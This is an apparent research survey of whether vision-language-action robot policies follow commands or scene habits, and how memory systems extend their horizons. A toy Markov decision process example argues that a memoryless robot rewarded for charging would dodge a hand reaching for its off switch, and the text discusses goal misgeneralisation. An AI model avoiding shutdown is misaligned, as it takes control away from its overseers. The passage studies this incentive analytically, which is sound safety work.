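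Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found the same tendency with a benchmark called LIBERO-CF, which assigns 50 new but feasible tasks to LIBERO's existing scenes. They recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the command. Over the whole benchmark, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8 per cent of trials and the object from the original task in 65.6 per cent, though an arm can touch both in one trial. On the tasks that only swap one object for another, π0.5 touched the requested object in 11.4 per cent of trials, close to the 13.0 per cent that Jiang and colleagues measured. OpenVLA-OFT, an older VLA, touched the requested object in 4.7 per cent of all trials.

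Fang and colleagues also tested π0.5 without a command. Over 50 trials, its grasps still centred mainly on the object it had learned to pick up in that scene, so such a policy can still act without an instruction.

Nonsense commands can have equally little effect. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced a command to put salad dressing in a basket with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx". The arm moved almost exactly as before, grasped the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket. They give this as an example, without a success rate. In larger trials, meaningless text usually worsens performance somewhat.

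### Why the scene is often enough

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a VLA's success depends on language. They trained one copy of a VLA normally and another on images alone, with the instructions masked, so that the second copy's successes couldn't come from following commands. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the copy without language succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, against 47.8 per cent for the normal one.

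They repeated the comparison on LIBERO. The table below shows their results for the copy without language alongside results from two other ways of removing a command's meaning. Jiang and colleagues replaced either the nouns or the whole sentence with random words, which can produce a command such as "Find the rusty umbrella and bring it to the cake." Fang and colleagues removed the words from π0.5 only at test time. Success always means completing the original task.

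| LIBERO suite | π0.5, normal command | π0.5, random nouns | π0.5, random sentence | π0.5, no words | VLA trained without words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% | 68.2% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% | 56.6% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% | 71.6% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% | 10.2% | 9.8% |

LIBERO-Goal is the exception because all ten of its tasks share one scene, so the image doesn't show whether the bowl belongs in the drawer or on the stove. A policy that chose one of the ten tasks at random and carried it out perfectly would score 10 per cent, which is about what π0.5 and the VLA trained without words achieve. The other models in the study by Jiang and colleagues also scored much lower when given random sentences. GR00T N1.7 fell from 97.5 to 4.0 per cent, FastWAM from 97.0 to 4.8, and LingBot-VA from 97.2 to 12.0.

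Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

Here $v$ is the image, $\ell$ the command and $a$ the movement. The left side, the *conditional mutual information*, measures how much information the command gives about the movement beyond what the image already gives. The right side, the *conditional entropy*, measures how uncertain the command is given only the image. If every demonstration in a scene carries the same command, that uncertainty is zero, so the command can't add any information about the movement. If ten commands are equally common in one scene, the uncertainty is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, and the policy needs the command because the image doesn't determine the task.

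The same point follows from Bayes' theorem, which splits the policy into a part that depends on the image alone and a correction for the command:

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v)\,\frac{p(\ell \mid a, v)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

When a scene has only one demonstrated task, the image already determines the command, so both probabilities in the fraction are 1. The policy then reduces to $p(a \mid v)$, which depends only on the image.

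This describes the training data, and it doesn't force a network to ignore the words. In LIBERO-Object, a network can reproduce every demonstration either by going to the object named in the command or by making the movement that belongs to the scene, so training penalises neither rule. Researchers can find out which rule the network has learned only by testing it where the two conflict. When Jiang and colleagues ran such a test, the robot's movements nearly always matched the scene rather than the command.

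A drop in success under strange wording shows that the words affect the arm, but not that the policy uses their meaning. In the table, the image is enough for 99.6 per cent success on LIBERO-Object, yet a random sentence reduced π0.5's successes by a third. Missing information can't explain the drop, because the policy didn't need the instruction. More likely, the unfamiliar input disturbed a movement that the scene would otherwise have triggered correctly.

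Relying on the scene also works badly in new surroundings. Lian and colleagues trained a vision-only policy on two large, varied collections of real robot recordings. Its error in predicting the recorded movements was 0.13, not far above the 0.08 for the policy with language. But it almost never succeeded in simulated scenes that looked different from the recordings.

### Instructions about how to move

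A planner may need to specify more than which object to fetch. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish instructions about what to do, such as "put the carrot on the plate", from instructions about how to do it, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". They tested five VLAs on simulated tasks with a small arm. When an attempt failed, a vision-language model received a video of the failure and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. Of the 50 corrections the researchers checked, 44 matched what had gone wrong.

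They then reran each failed attempt from the same starting position in three ways. One rerun added the correction to the command. Another added an inverted correction, with left swapped for right or up for down. The third, a plain retry, kept the original command and changed only the random noise the policy uses to generate its movements. The three general-purpose VLAs had failed 390 times. When these attempts were rerun, 28.2 per cent succeeded with the plain retry, 12.8 per cent with the correction and 11.8 per cent with the inverted correction.

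The comparison with the retry is a little unfair to the corrected runs, because they kept the noise that had already led to failure. Comparing good advice with its opposite avoids that problem, and no model did significantly better with the good advice. That includes the two VLAs from projects that set out to improve instruction following, one of which was LangForce. When a second model supplied a new instruction for each small step while the robot worked, success fell from 69.4 per cent without guidance to 56.5 per cent for the general-purpose VLAs, and from 62.8 to 45.8 per cent for the other two.

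Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is how developers label recordings. In common datasets, one sentence covers a whole demonstration. The text stays the same while the robot approaches, grasps, lifts and carries, so a network can learn to use the sentence mainly as a label that identifies the task without describing how to do it. Consistent with this account, Zhou and colleagues observed that a policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given one command to do both.

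To test the explanation, Park and colleagues kept the same demonstrations but replaced the text that went with them. A language model wrote 272,662 short instructions for 43,771 demonstrations, each describing the robot's movement in one segment. In about 84 per cent of episodes with policies trained on these instructions, the arm ended up further in the stated direction after a correction that way than after the opposite correction. The figure was about 53 per cent for the original models and for controls given the same extra training with the old labels, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

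The improvement barely extended beyond the kinds of words in the new training text. The researchers built three tasks in which only the instruction reveals what the robot must do. In one, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot and the instruction says which side is open. In every successful run, whichever model was used, the robot passed over the barrier. In the other two tasks, the instruction names the end of the carrot to grasp or the half of a towel on which to put a spoon. The retrained policies complied in 35.3 per cent of their successful runs on the carrot-grasping task and 44.4 per cent on the towel task, no better than chance. Nearly all the new training sentences described directions of movement, and hardly any mentioned parts of objects. The policies had learned to respond to some additional words but had not gained a general ability to take advice.

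### What the network encodes and what moves the arm

Perhaps the command gets lost somewhere inside the network. Jiang and colleagues checked this with *linear probes*. A probe is a simple statistical model that tries to read a particular fact from a network's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. For each possible object $c$, it computes a weighted sum of the activations $h$ and then picks the object with the highest score:

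$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c\,(w_c^\top h + b_c)$$

The researchers fitted the probe's parameters $w_c$ and $b_c$ on some scene-command pairs and tested the probe on others, without changing the policy. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, before and after fine-tuning. When the command contained "milk" in a ketchup scene, the probes detected "milk" in the activations, even though the arm reached for the ketchup.

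The probes read the activations at the positions of the command's own words, which included the object's name. The result therefore rules out the complete loss of the name, but it does not show whether the network has connected the name to the carton in the image. In one example, when the command changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the attention from the words for the target stayed on the tomato sauce in the image, and the arm grasped the tomato sauce under both commands.

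A simplified policy shows how a network can hold information that hardly affects its behaviour. Let $s$ be −1 if the object that belongs to the scene is on the left and +1 if it is on the right, let $g$ give the side of the requested object in the same way, and suppose that the direction of movement is

$$a = s + 0.05\,g$$

If the familiar object is on the left and the requested one is on the right, $a$ is −0.95 and the arm goes left. A probe could still read $g$ without error, because $g$ is in the activations and the probe learns its own weights. The arm's direction depends on the weights the policy learned in training. Changing the command changes the output from −1.05 to −0.95, but the arm still goes left.

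Something similar seems to happen in the real networks. Jiang and colleagues converted the activations of intermediate layers into the movements they would produce, using one successful run for each model. Changing the command to name another object in the scene altered these movements more than naming an absent object did, and a random sentence altered them most. The new command affected the calculation, but in most trials the arm didn't go to the new object.

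To find out which activations matter for the movement, researchers have to interfere with them. *Activation patching* does this in three steps. The researcher runs the network on the correct command and stores its activations, then runs it on an altered command, and finally repeats the altered run with one layer's activations replaced by the stored ones. The effect of layer $k$ is the resulting change in some measure $M$ of the output:

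$$\text{effect}(k) = M(\text{altered run with layer } k \text{ restored}) - M(\text{altered run})$$

Wulff and Cangelosi used the error in predicting the recorded movement as $M$. If restoring one layer removes much of the error that the altered command caused, the movement depends on information in that layer. Each layer needs its own run, so they first scanned the action modules with *attribution patching*, an approximation that needs less computation. It estimates the effect of restoring a layer from gradients (the rates at which the error changes with each activation). They applied it to 10,000 moments from LIBERO's long tasks.

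By this estimate, reversing a direction, such as changing "the left plate" to "the right plate", had the largest effect in the early layers of both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Replacing a noun with the name of an object that wasn't in the scene had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T N1.7 it had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which is consistent with how little random nouns reduced performance in most of LIBERO. The result for directions is less certain in π0.5, where the approximation's correlation with true activation patching was only 0.089, compared with 0.946 in GR00T N1.7. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods disagreed about the sign of the effect.

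These experiments show that language influences the movement, but not that it does so correctly, because Wulff and Cangelosi compared every output with the recording for the original command. A network that swerved at random when given the word "right" could also show a large effect. Wulff and Cangelosi also cite work by Grant and colleagues, who restored nearly the same behaviour in a run with an empty command by inserting activations from the images. The two results are compatible, because a command can change the details of a movement while the scene determines which task the robot carries out.

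Fine-tuning appears to strengthen the influence of the scene. In π0.5 before fine-tuning, commands that named the same object produced similar activations, whatever the scene. After fine-tuning on LIBERO-Object, the activations in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene, although a probe could still find the object's name. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this change causes the failures, but it is what one would expect if narrow training led the network to rely more on the scene than on the command.

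### Policies that follow the command more closely

Most of the tests used policies trained on one task per scene, and the results improve with different data or different methods. These failures therefore don't show that VLAs in general can't follow instructions.

*Counterfactual action guidance*, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, changes only how the robot uses a trained policy. The software computes one movement from the images and the command, $a_{\text{full}}$, and another from the images alone, $a_{\text{vision}}$. The difference between them is the contribution of the command, which the method then exaggerates:

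$$a = a_{\text{vision}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{vision}})$$

Suppose the policy would move the gripper 10 centimetres to the left given only the images, and 2 centimetres to the left given the images and the command. The command then contributes 8 centimetres to the right. With $\omega$ at 1.5, the value the team used for π0.5, that contribution grows to 12 centimetres, so the gripper moves 2 centimetres to the right.

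On LIBERO-CF, the method raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8 to 40.5 per cent, and to 46.3 per cent when a separately trained vision-only network supplied $a_{\text{vision}}$. That version raised success at the requested tasks from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent, but the arm still touched the original object more often than the requested one. On a real arm, the same version raised success by 17.2 percentage points on average. The method can only amplify an effect that the command already has. If the command shifts the movement by a millimetre, amplifying that shift to one and a half millimetres won't help, and a much larger $\omega$ makes the movements inaccurate.

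A little more data can have the same effect. In real-world tests, Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and varied how many it got for the alternative tasks. With no demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket, the robot succeeded in none of ten trials. With one demonstration it succeeded in two trials, and with two demonstrations it succeeded in eight, without any guidance. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, but the tendency isn't deeply fixed if two demonstrations can largely overcome it.

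The remedy that Lian and colleagues propose works during training. It goes back to the fraction in Bayes' theorem, which shrinks to 1 when the image determines the command. LangForce adds 64 learned tokens to the vision-language model, whose activations are all that the action module receives. Each token can draw only on what comes before it in the input. In one branch of the training, the action tokens stand before the command, so they can contain information only from the images. In the other branch they stand after it and can use both. Besides the usual error in predicting movements, training rewards the network for

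$$\log p(\ell \mid v, h_a) - \log p(\ell \mid v)$$

where $h_a$ stands for the activations of the action tokens in the image-only branch. The reward is high when these activations make the command easier to guess than the images alone do. At work, the robot uses only the branch that includes the command.

On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark whose scenes differ from the training data, LangForce raised the success rate from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent. The extra tokens alone accounted for only 2.3 points of the gain. A test on a real arm is more informative about following commands, because four vegetables appeared in the same scene and the robot had to use the command to determine which one to pick up. With 100 demonstrations for each vegetable, the success rate rose from 59.2 to 80.8 per cent. In the tests by Park and colleagues, though, corrections did not reliably improve LangForce's performance.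 LangForce seems to help a policy pick the right task, but not to follow advice on how to carry it out.

The strongest evidence that instructions can override patterns in a policy's training data comes from Physical Intelligence. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a VLA of about five billion parameters trained on data from many robots, videos of people, and both good and failed attempts. Its training text includes separate instructions for the steps of a task and notes on how well the robot performed. The company tested commands that contradicted two patterns in the data. In the recordings, clearing a table always meant putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the company told the robot to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. The recordings also showed food going from the fridge to the microwave, so the company asked the robot to move it from the microwave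 to the fridge.

π0.7 got considerably further with both tasks than π0.5 and π0.6 did. For the journey back to the fridge, words weren't enough. The policy also needed *subgoal images*, pictures of the scene as it should look a few seconds later. A separate image-generation model produces these from the command and the current view. This gives the policy a goal in a form that it can compare with its camera images, but it also moves part of the work of interpreting the command to another network.

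In a broader test, π0.7 received sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, and again followed far more of them than its predecessors did. It also coped better with unusual descriptions, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". The company that developed π0.7 ran these tests itself, and they measure progress through a task or the share of instructions followed, not how often the arm went for the usual object when the command named another. Ai and colleagues also admit that their dataset is too large for them to be certain which tasks are new. Still, the results make it unlikely that disregarding commands is inherent in the design. π0.7 was tested without further training for particular tasks, whereas the policies that took the ketchup had just been trained to associate that scene with ketchup.

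### Disregarding a command without having a goal

In LIBERO-Object, the object π0.5 favours changes with the scene. The scenes share objects, and the milk is the usual target in one scene but stands unused in several others. If π0.5 had a persistent objective of getting milk into the basket, it should go for the milk in those scenes too. Instead, it leaves an object alone in one scene and takes it in another even when asked for something else. This is a scene habit, a link between a scene and a movement, though it can look like a preference when a robot takes the ketchup after someone asks for the milk.

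When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm took the soup. If they moved the target by more than a small distance, the arm went to the old position, and the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. π0.5 tolerated roughly twice the displacement before it failed as well. In each case, an observer could have predicted the arm's movement by assuming that it would repeat what it had learned in that setting, but not by assuming that it was trying to get the salad dressing.

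Poor perception could produce some of the same errors. A person who wants their glasses and reaches for them in the dark also grasps at air if somebody has moved them, but would then feel around for them. Zhou and colleagues describe the familiar grasp and no search, though they give only individual examples and no counts. Their results make habit the more likely explanation but don't rule out a goal combined with poor perception.

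Removing the familiar object from a scene also makes the policy easier to redirect. Fang and colleagues did this in 15 of their tasks and gave the same new commands as before. Averaged over three VLAs, the gripper touched the requested object in 64.4 per cent of trials, up from 39.0, and success rose from 20 to 40 per cent. This is consistent with a habit triggered by the sight of the object. It is weaker evidence than the change in the favoured object from scene to scene, because a policy with a real preference for the object would also have nothing to pursue once it was gone.

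π0.7 provides a different kind of evidence. After many demonstrations of clearing tables, one might suspect that it had acquired a lasting objective of keeping dishes out of the bin. To the extent that it puts dishes in the bin when told to, it has no such objective, or only a weak one. None of this excludes *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues an outcome that its training favoured by accident, but a policy that closes its gripper on nothing isn't pursuing any outcome competently.

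The first premise of the argument against goals therefore needs amending. The command comes from outside, but in a familiar scene it may decide very little. The behaviour still has an outside source, the people who chose which task to demonstrate there, but their choice reaches the robot through its parameters instead of the planner's text. This matters for control because a planner can change its text instantly, but the new text may not stop an arm that is following a habit it learned for that scene.

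## Short horizons, memory and persistent goals

The argument against attributing goals to these robots assumes that a command covers only seconds and that nothing carries over to the next one. "Short" can describe how far ahead a robot plans its movements, how far back its memory reaches, or how far off a consequence can be and still affect what the robot does. A robot may plan its movements one second ahead and remember the last 15 minutes, but neither figure determines how distant a consequence can affect its behavior.

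### Three horizons

The *output horizon* is how far ahead the policy specifies movements at one time. Recent action chunks range from 16 actions in *MemoryWAM* (2026) to 50 in some of the tests in *Mem4Act* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). At 30 actions a second, that is about 0.5 to 1.7 seconds. Robots often don't finish a chunk. In the simulated tests in *Divide-and-Remember* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the network outputs 20 actions, and the arm carries out 16 before the network runs again. A short output horizon is weak evidence about goals, since a chess program outputs only one move at a time, however many moves ahead it has searched.

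The *memory horizon* is how far back the policy's inputs reach. In the basic design it is zero.

The *consequence horizon* is how far ahead an effect can lie and still influence the choice of action. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define a version of it for reinforcement learning, which they call the credit assignment length. Let $G_n(a)$ be the expected total score over the next $n$ ticks if the robot takes action $a$ now, and let $a^*$ be an action that is best over the whole attempt. The length is then

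$$c = \min\{\,n : G_n(a^*) > G_n(a)\ \text{for every action } a \text{ that is not best}\,\}$$

In the example of the box that blocks the cup, suppose that only the grasp earns a score, and that it comes sixty ticks after the push. If $n$ is below about 60, pushing looks no better than waiting, so a policy has to be sensitive to consequences that far ahead to have a reason to push.

| Horizon | VLA of the basic design, trained by imitation | Longer cases |
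|---|---|---|
| Output | About half a second to two seconds | Much the same |
| Memory | None beyond the current observation | Up to a minute of images, or 15 minutes of written notes |
| Consequence | Training sets none, because it uses no scores | Under reinforcement learning, usually up to the end of one attempt, which may last seconds or minutes |

A policy trained by imitation may still copy movements that a person chose with later steps in mind. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor $\gamma$ can further shorten the horizon over which consequences count. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward 69 timesteps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. At 50 timesteps a second, that is 1.4 seconds away.

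A longer memory doesn't automatically bring a longer consequence horizon. Ni and colleagues separated the two in two simulated mazes. In the first, the learner sees at the start whether the goal will be up or down at the far end of a corridor, then must walk the whole length and turn the right way. Any step that isn't forward brings an immediate penalty, so the task needs a long memory but a consequence horizon of only one step. In the second maze, the information is one step behind the starting point, so the best first move is backwards, and its reward comes only at the far end. Transformers, the type of network behind language models and most VLAs, solved the first maze with memory lengths of up to 1,500 steps. They failed in the second at 250 steps, although they could remember for much longer.

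A policy can also prepare for the distant future without memory if the preparation leaves a visible trace. In Umbrella Length, a task included in Ni and colleagues' survey of benchmarks, the first choice matters only at the end, up to 100 steps later. The best policy needs no memory because the observation shows whether the learner took the umbrella.

### A goal that needs no memory

A *Markov decision process* models a situation in which the future depends on the present state and the actions taken from it, but not on how the system reached that state. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s,a)$ and the discount $\gamma$.

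The highest total score that can follow an action is then also a function of the present state and that action alone:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

A policy that always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$ is optimal, and it can choose that action from the current state $s$ alone. So at least one optimal policy is memoryless, although others may use memory, for instance to alternate between two equally good actions. Ni and colleagues derive the same result from a more general theorem that an optimal policy never needs a longer history than is needed to predict the reward and the next observation. In a Markov decision process, the current state is enough to predict both.

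A simple example is a robot on a track of five cells, with a charger in cell 4. At each tick it can move one cell or stay still, and it scores 1 for every tick it begins on the charger. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, staying on the charger forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 10$, and each cell of distance from the charger multiplies that value by 0.9.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (charger) | 5 |
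|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | Right | Right | Right | Stay | Left |
| Value | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

The five actions in the middle row are the whole policy. If somebody carries the robot from the charger to cell 1, it returns in three moves, and it would do the same next year after any number of restarts. It keeps no record of having been on the charger. Its tendency to go there is stored in the table's fixed entries, as a neural network's would be in its weights.

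This robot does rather badly, though, by the standards for a persistent objective. If its owner moves the charger to cell 2, the table still sends the robot to cell 4, because its habit is tied to a place. A slightly better robot observes its own position $x$ and the charger's position $c$, and moves in the direction given by the sign of $c - x$. This policy is also memoryless, but it follows the charger when the scene changes, because the robot observes more and its rule uses the extra information.

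Even a memoryless policy can have a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose the robot is on the charger and can observe a hand coming toward its off switch. If it stays, it scores 1 for this tick and nothing afterwards. If it moves to cell 3, the hand misses and doesn't return, and the robot can go back to the charger. The move is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. If $\gamma$ were zero, both choices would be worth 1 and the robot would have no reason to dodge. The reason to avoid the switch comes from the consequence horizon and doesn't depend on whether the robot has a memory.

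The example proves that a goal can persist without memory, but not that a VLA is likely to have such a goal. The little robot's reward was the same throughout, so one outcome could shape every entry in its table. A VLA learns from demonstrations of many different commands, which share no single outcome. The policies that kept taking the ketchup show that tendencies persist in the weights of real networks, but those tendencies were toward movements and changed with the scene.

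### What a policy without memory cannot do

A camera image rarely contains everything relevant to the future. If the little robot could see the charger only from the neighbouring cells, it would sometimes have to guess which way to go, even though its weights would still favour the charger.

Yu and colleagues define when this becomes a problem. Let $o$ be the current observation, $h$ the whole history before it, and $h_k$ the last $k$ steps of that history. Write $e(a \mid \ldots)$ for the probability that an expert with the given information takes action $a$. The memory length of a task is the shortest stretch of history from which an expert could act just as well as with all of it:

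$$l_{\text{mem}} = \min\{\,k : e(a \mid o, h_k) = e(a \mid o, h)\ \text{for every action, at every moment}\,\}$$

A policy that receives the last $l_{\text{ctx}}$ steps faces a *memory problem* exactly when $l_{\text{mem}} > l_{\text{ctx}}$. In one example, the robot watches a video of a cube being moved and then has to move the cube the same way. One video shows a gripper lifting the cube and another shows a peg pushing it. The scene afterwards is identical, so a policy that receives only the current image can't determine which method to use.

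Under this definition, a memoryless policy can't do three things. First, it can't track progress that the scene doesn't show. It can see what remains to be done on a half-folded shirt, but it can't tell from a sink full of dishes whether the soap is already in the water. Second, it can't resume an interrupted plan unless the scene shows where it left off. It can continue folding the shirt, but it has to restart an interrupted count. Third, it can't keep an aim that arose during the episode, such as opening the drawer in which somebody has just hidden a toy. Such an aim depends on an event that is no longer visible, and the fixed weights can't contain it because the event happened after training.

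A policy without memory often falls back on a habit. Yu and colleagues ran π0.5 without memory on a real robot and asked it to draw patterns after watching a video demonstration. It failed in nine of ten trials, and eight of those failures began with the same leftward movement, whatever the video had shown.

### How MEM adds a memory

Physical Intelligence presented a memory system for its π0.6 model in March 2026. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, divide the work between a high-level policy, which decides what to do next and what to write down, and a low-level policy, which moves the robot:

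$$p(A, \ell', m' \mid O, m, g) \approx \pi_{\text{HL}}(\ell', m' \mid o, m, g)\;\pi_{\text{LL}}(A \mid O_K, \ell', g)$$

Here $g$ is the overall task in words, such as "clean up the kitchen", and $m$ is the written memory so far. From these and the current observation $o$, the high-level policy $\pi_{\text{HL}}$ produces a subtask instruction $\ell'$ and a new version of the memory, $m'$. The low-level policy $\pi_{\text{LL}}$ turns the subtask instruction into an action chunk $A$. It also receives $O_K$, the observations from the last $K$ steps, which is far shorter than the whole history $O$, but not the written memory. The high-level policy runs less often than the low-level one.

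During a kitchen task, the memory might read "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter". After the robot picks up a bowl, the high-level policy rewrites the text to include that. To train the policy to do this, the researchers gave a language model the sequence of subtasks from each recorded episode, marked as successes or failures. They instructed it to summarise whatever was still relevant to the rest of the task and leave out unneeded detail, then used its summaries as training targets. For example, separate descriptions of three bowls of different colours become "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet".

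A simple list of past subtask instructions worked significantly worse than the rewritten summary. In the demonstrations, "pick up the bowl" usually appears once, because people seldom fail. A robot may fail four times and accumulate four copies of the instruction, a history unlike anything in its training. The summary doesn't need to change until the bowl is in the gripper.

The low-level policy's memory consists of images. During initial training it received six observations, one second apart, so its memory covered five seconds. For some tasks, further training extended this to 18 frames covering 54 seconds. Processing every old frame in full would make the robot too slow, so the image encoder passes only a description of the present moment to the rest of the network. To include information from the past in that description, every fourth layer of the encoder compares each patch of the image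 with the same patch at earlier moments.

Torne and colleagues tested the system on tasks that required up to fifteen minutes of memory. In one, the robot fetched ingredients and cookware for a recipe from the fridge, drawers and cabinets, and then had to remember to close the doors. In another, it cleaned a kitchen, including washing both sides of the plates. The system needed both its image memory and its written notes. Without the images, it could get stuck washing the same plate because it had no record of how long it had been washing. Without the notes, it could lose track of the steps or leave doors open.

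Shorter tests show more exactly what π0.6 lacks without memory. In one, a person put an object in one of four drawers while the robot watched, and the robot had to fetch it without opening a wrong drawer. The memoryless policy succeeded 25 per cent of the time, the rate expected from picking a drawer at random. In another, the robot had to put exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder. The memoryless policy could not tell whether to add another scoop, and it succeeded 50 per cent of the time. On folding shirts, building boxes and other tasks where the robot can see what to do next, it did about as well as the version with memory.

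Memory also changed what the robot did after a failure. Without it, π0.6 tended to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp at a chopstick or keep pulling at the wrong side of a fridge door. With memory, it adjusted the grasp or tried the other side. Trying another method after a failure is one sign of a goal rather than a habit, but the way the policy was trained weakens that evidence here. The researchers collected examples in which a person successfully corrected a failed attempt, and they kept the failure in the policy's memory during training. The policy may simply have learned to pull on the other side after a failed pull on one. Switching to a method that no demonstrator had used would be better evidence of a goal.

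### Remembering progress is not the same as holding the goal

The task $g$ appears in both factors of MEM's formula. The software supplies it again every time either policy runs, even fifteen minutes into the job. The system itself carries forward $m$, an account of what it has done. That account doesn't have to include the purpose of the work, since "I placed a plate in the cabinet" fits tidying a kitchen, looking for a lost spoon and several other tasks.

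An accountant preparing the annual accounts remembers the assignment as well as which invoices they have checked, so they can carry on if the manager's email disappears. It is unclear whether MEM could carry on without $g$. Jobs in its training data follow familiar patterns, so the high-level policy might infer from its own notes that it was cleaning a kitchen and continue. The goal would then be preserved in the notes, but only for as long as the notes were kept.

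A later system comes closer to writing down its aims. Xu, Li and Ye (2026), in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, train the high-level model to record its next step as well as the completed ones. When the task is to turn on a radio, the memory may include "I am going to pick up the red radio", which the model receives at its next decision. The high-level model still receives the overall instruction every time, but the low-level policy no longer does and works only from the subtask and the current observation.

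Memory makes a difference when the view is ambiguous. In one run without memory, the robot picked up the radio and the model's next instruction was to put it down, skipping the button. With memory, the text recorded that pressing the button came next. Adding memory raised the average share of stages completed from 30 to 40 per cent on the radio task and from 41.7 to 63.9 per cent when a simulated humanoid sorted a package. On a short pick-and-place task with a real robot, the share rose only from 62.5 to 66.3 per cent, as expected when there is little to remember. Xu and colleagues do not report how much the simulation results vary between runs, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

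After a failed grasp on the real robot, the model could detect that the object was not secure, issue a subtask to reopen the gripper and try again, without a separately programmed recovery routine. Reopening the gripper was a small aim that arose during the episode and lasted long enough to guide the next movement, which a memoryless policy couldn't have managed without a visible cue. This aim served only the instruction. The system can form and keep subgoals, but Xu and colleagues' results give no reason to think it would keep the main goal if the instruction changed.

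### "Nothing carries over" in late 2026

*MemoryWAM*, from June 2026, still describes most VLAs as mapping the current observation directly to actions. Its own system, which also learns to predict video, keeps the first frames of the task, recent frames and a compressed record of everything between. On RMBench, a simulated benchmark of two-armed tasks that require memory, its success rate was about 70 percentage points higher than that of methods using only current or very recent images.

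Many similar studies followed in the autumn, and many of them used RoboMME, a simulated benchmark with 16 tasks. The robot must count repetitions, keep track of hidden objects, refer back to an earlier moment or reproduce a movement it has watched. The standard π0.5 without memory succeeds about 18 per cent of the time, and the best earlier memory method that didn't rely on privileged information reached 44.5 per cent.

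The new systems store the past in different forms. Yu and colleagues train a selector to keep the 64 image patches most useful for choosing the next action. Zhang and colleagues compress the history into 512 vectors. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a running summary with individual frames retrieved for the task. *LTM* (2026) keeps a sequence of codes for the changes the robot's interactions have caused. *ECoMEM* (2026) records explicit facts and updates them only when the images and the robot's state support a change. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) adds a memory around the trained policy without further training.

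| Source | RoboMME, no memory | RoboMME, with memory | Real robot, no memory | Real robot, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 17.9% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 87.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 17.9% | 49.2% | 15.0% | 62.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 17.9% | 49.9% | 28.0% | 81.5% |
| *LTM* | 17.9% | 58.5% | 11.3% | 82.5% |
| *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* | 32.7% | 67.2% | – | – |
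| *ECoMEM* | – | – | 8.6% | 86.1% |

The real-robot tasks differ between rows, and the researchers chose them because they require memory, so the figures shouldn't be read as gains for robots in general. Within each row, though, the improvement is large. *MemBodied* (Pala, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate 7.81 times that of a stateless policy on five RMBench tasks. The ratio is high partly because stateless policies seldom succeed on those tasks.

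A policy can have a memory without using it, much as the policies in LIBERO encoded the name of the requested object without going to it. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by replacing the robot's history with one from another attempt at the same task, while keeping the current images and instruction correct. Their better method trains the memory first, so that it already contains useful information when the policy starts learning to act. With that method, the substitution reduced success from 49.9 to 16.1 per cent, slightly below the level without any memory. When they trained the memory and policy together from the beginning, success fell only from 33.4 to 16.6 per cent. In the memory-first system, at least, information from earlier in the episode strongly influences the robot's behaviour.

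Wang and colleagues tested whether their running summary records how far an episode has progressed. A small readout estimated the fraction completed, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a mean squared error of 0.034. Always guessing the midpoint would give about 0.083 if the moments were evenly spread, so the summary tracks progress roughly. On the real robot, success at picking something up exactly three times rose from 20 to 80 per cent. Following an object under shuffled cups remained difficult, with 40 per cent success, and a simpler memory did better on that task.

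For tasks that need it, a policy's past can now influence its behaviour for minutes. The premise that nothing carries over fits the basic design but no longer the best systems. A weaker form of it still holds, because these memories generally cover a single episode. Wang and colleagues reset theirs between episodes, so only the weights stay the same from one attempt to the next.

### From minutes to weeks

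Developers intend to remove that limit as well. Torne and colleagues suggest extending memory beyond a single episode to "weeks, months, or years of deployment". Physical Intelligence describes a future in which a user asks for dinner at six and a clean house on Wednesdays, and the robot keeps track of the resulting plan for days or weeks.

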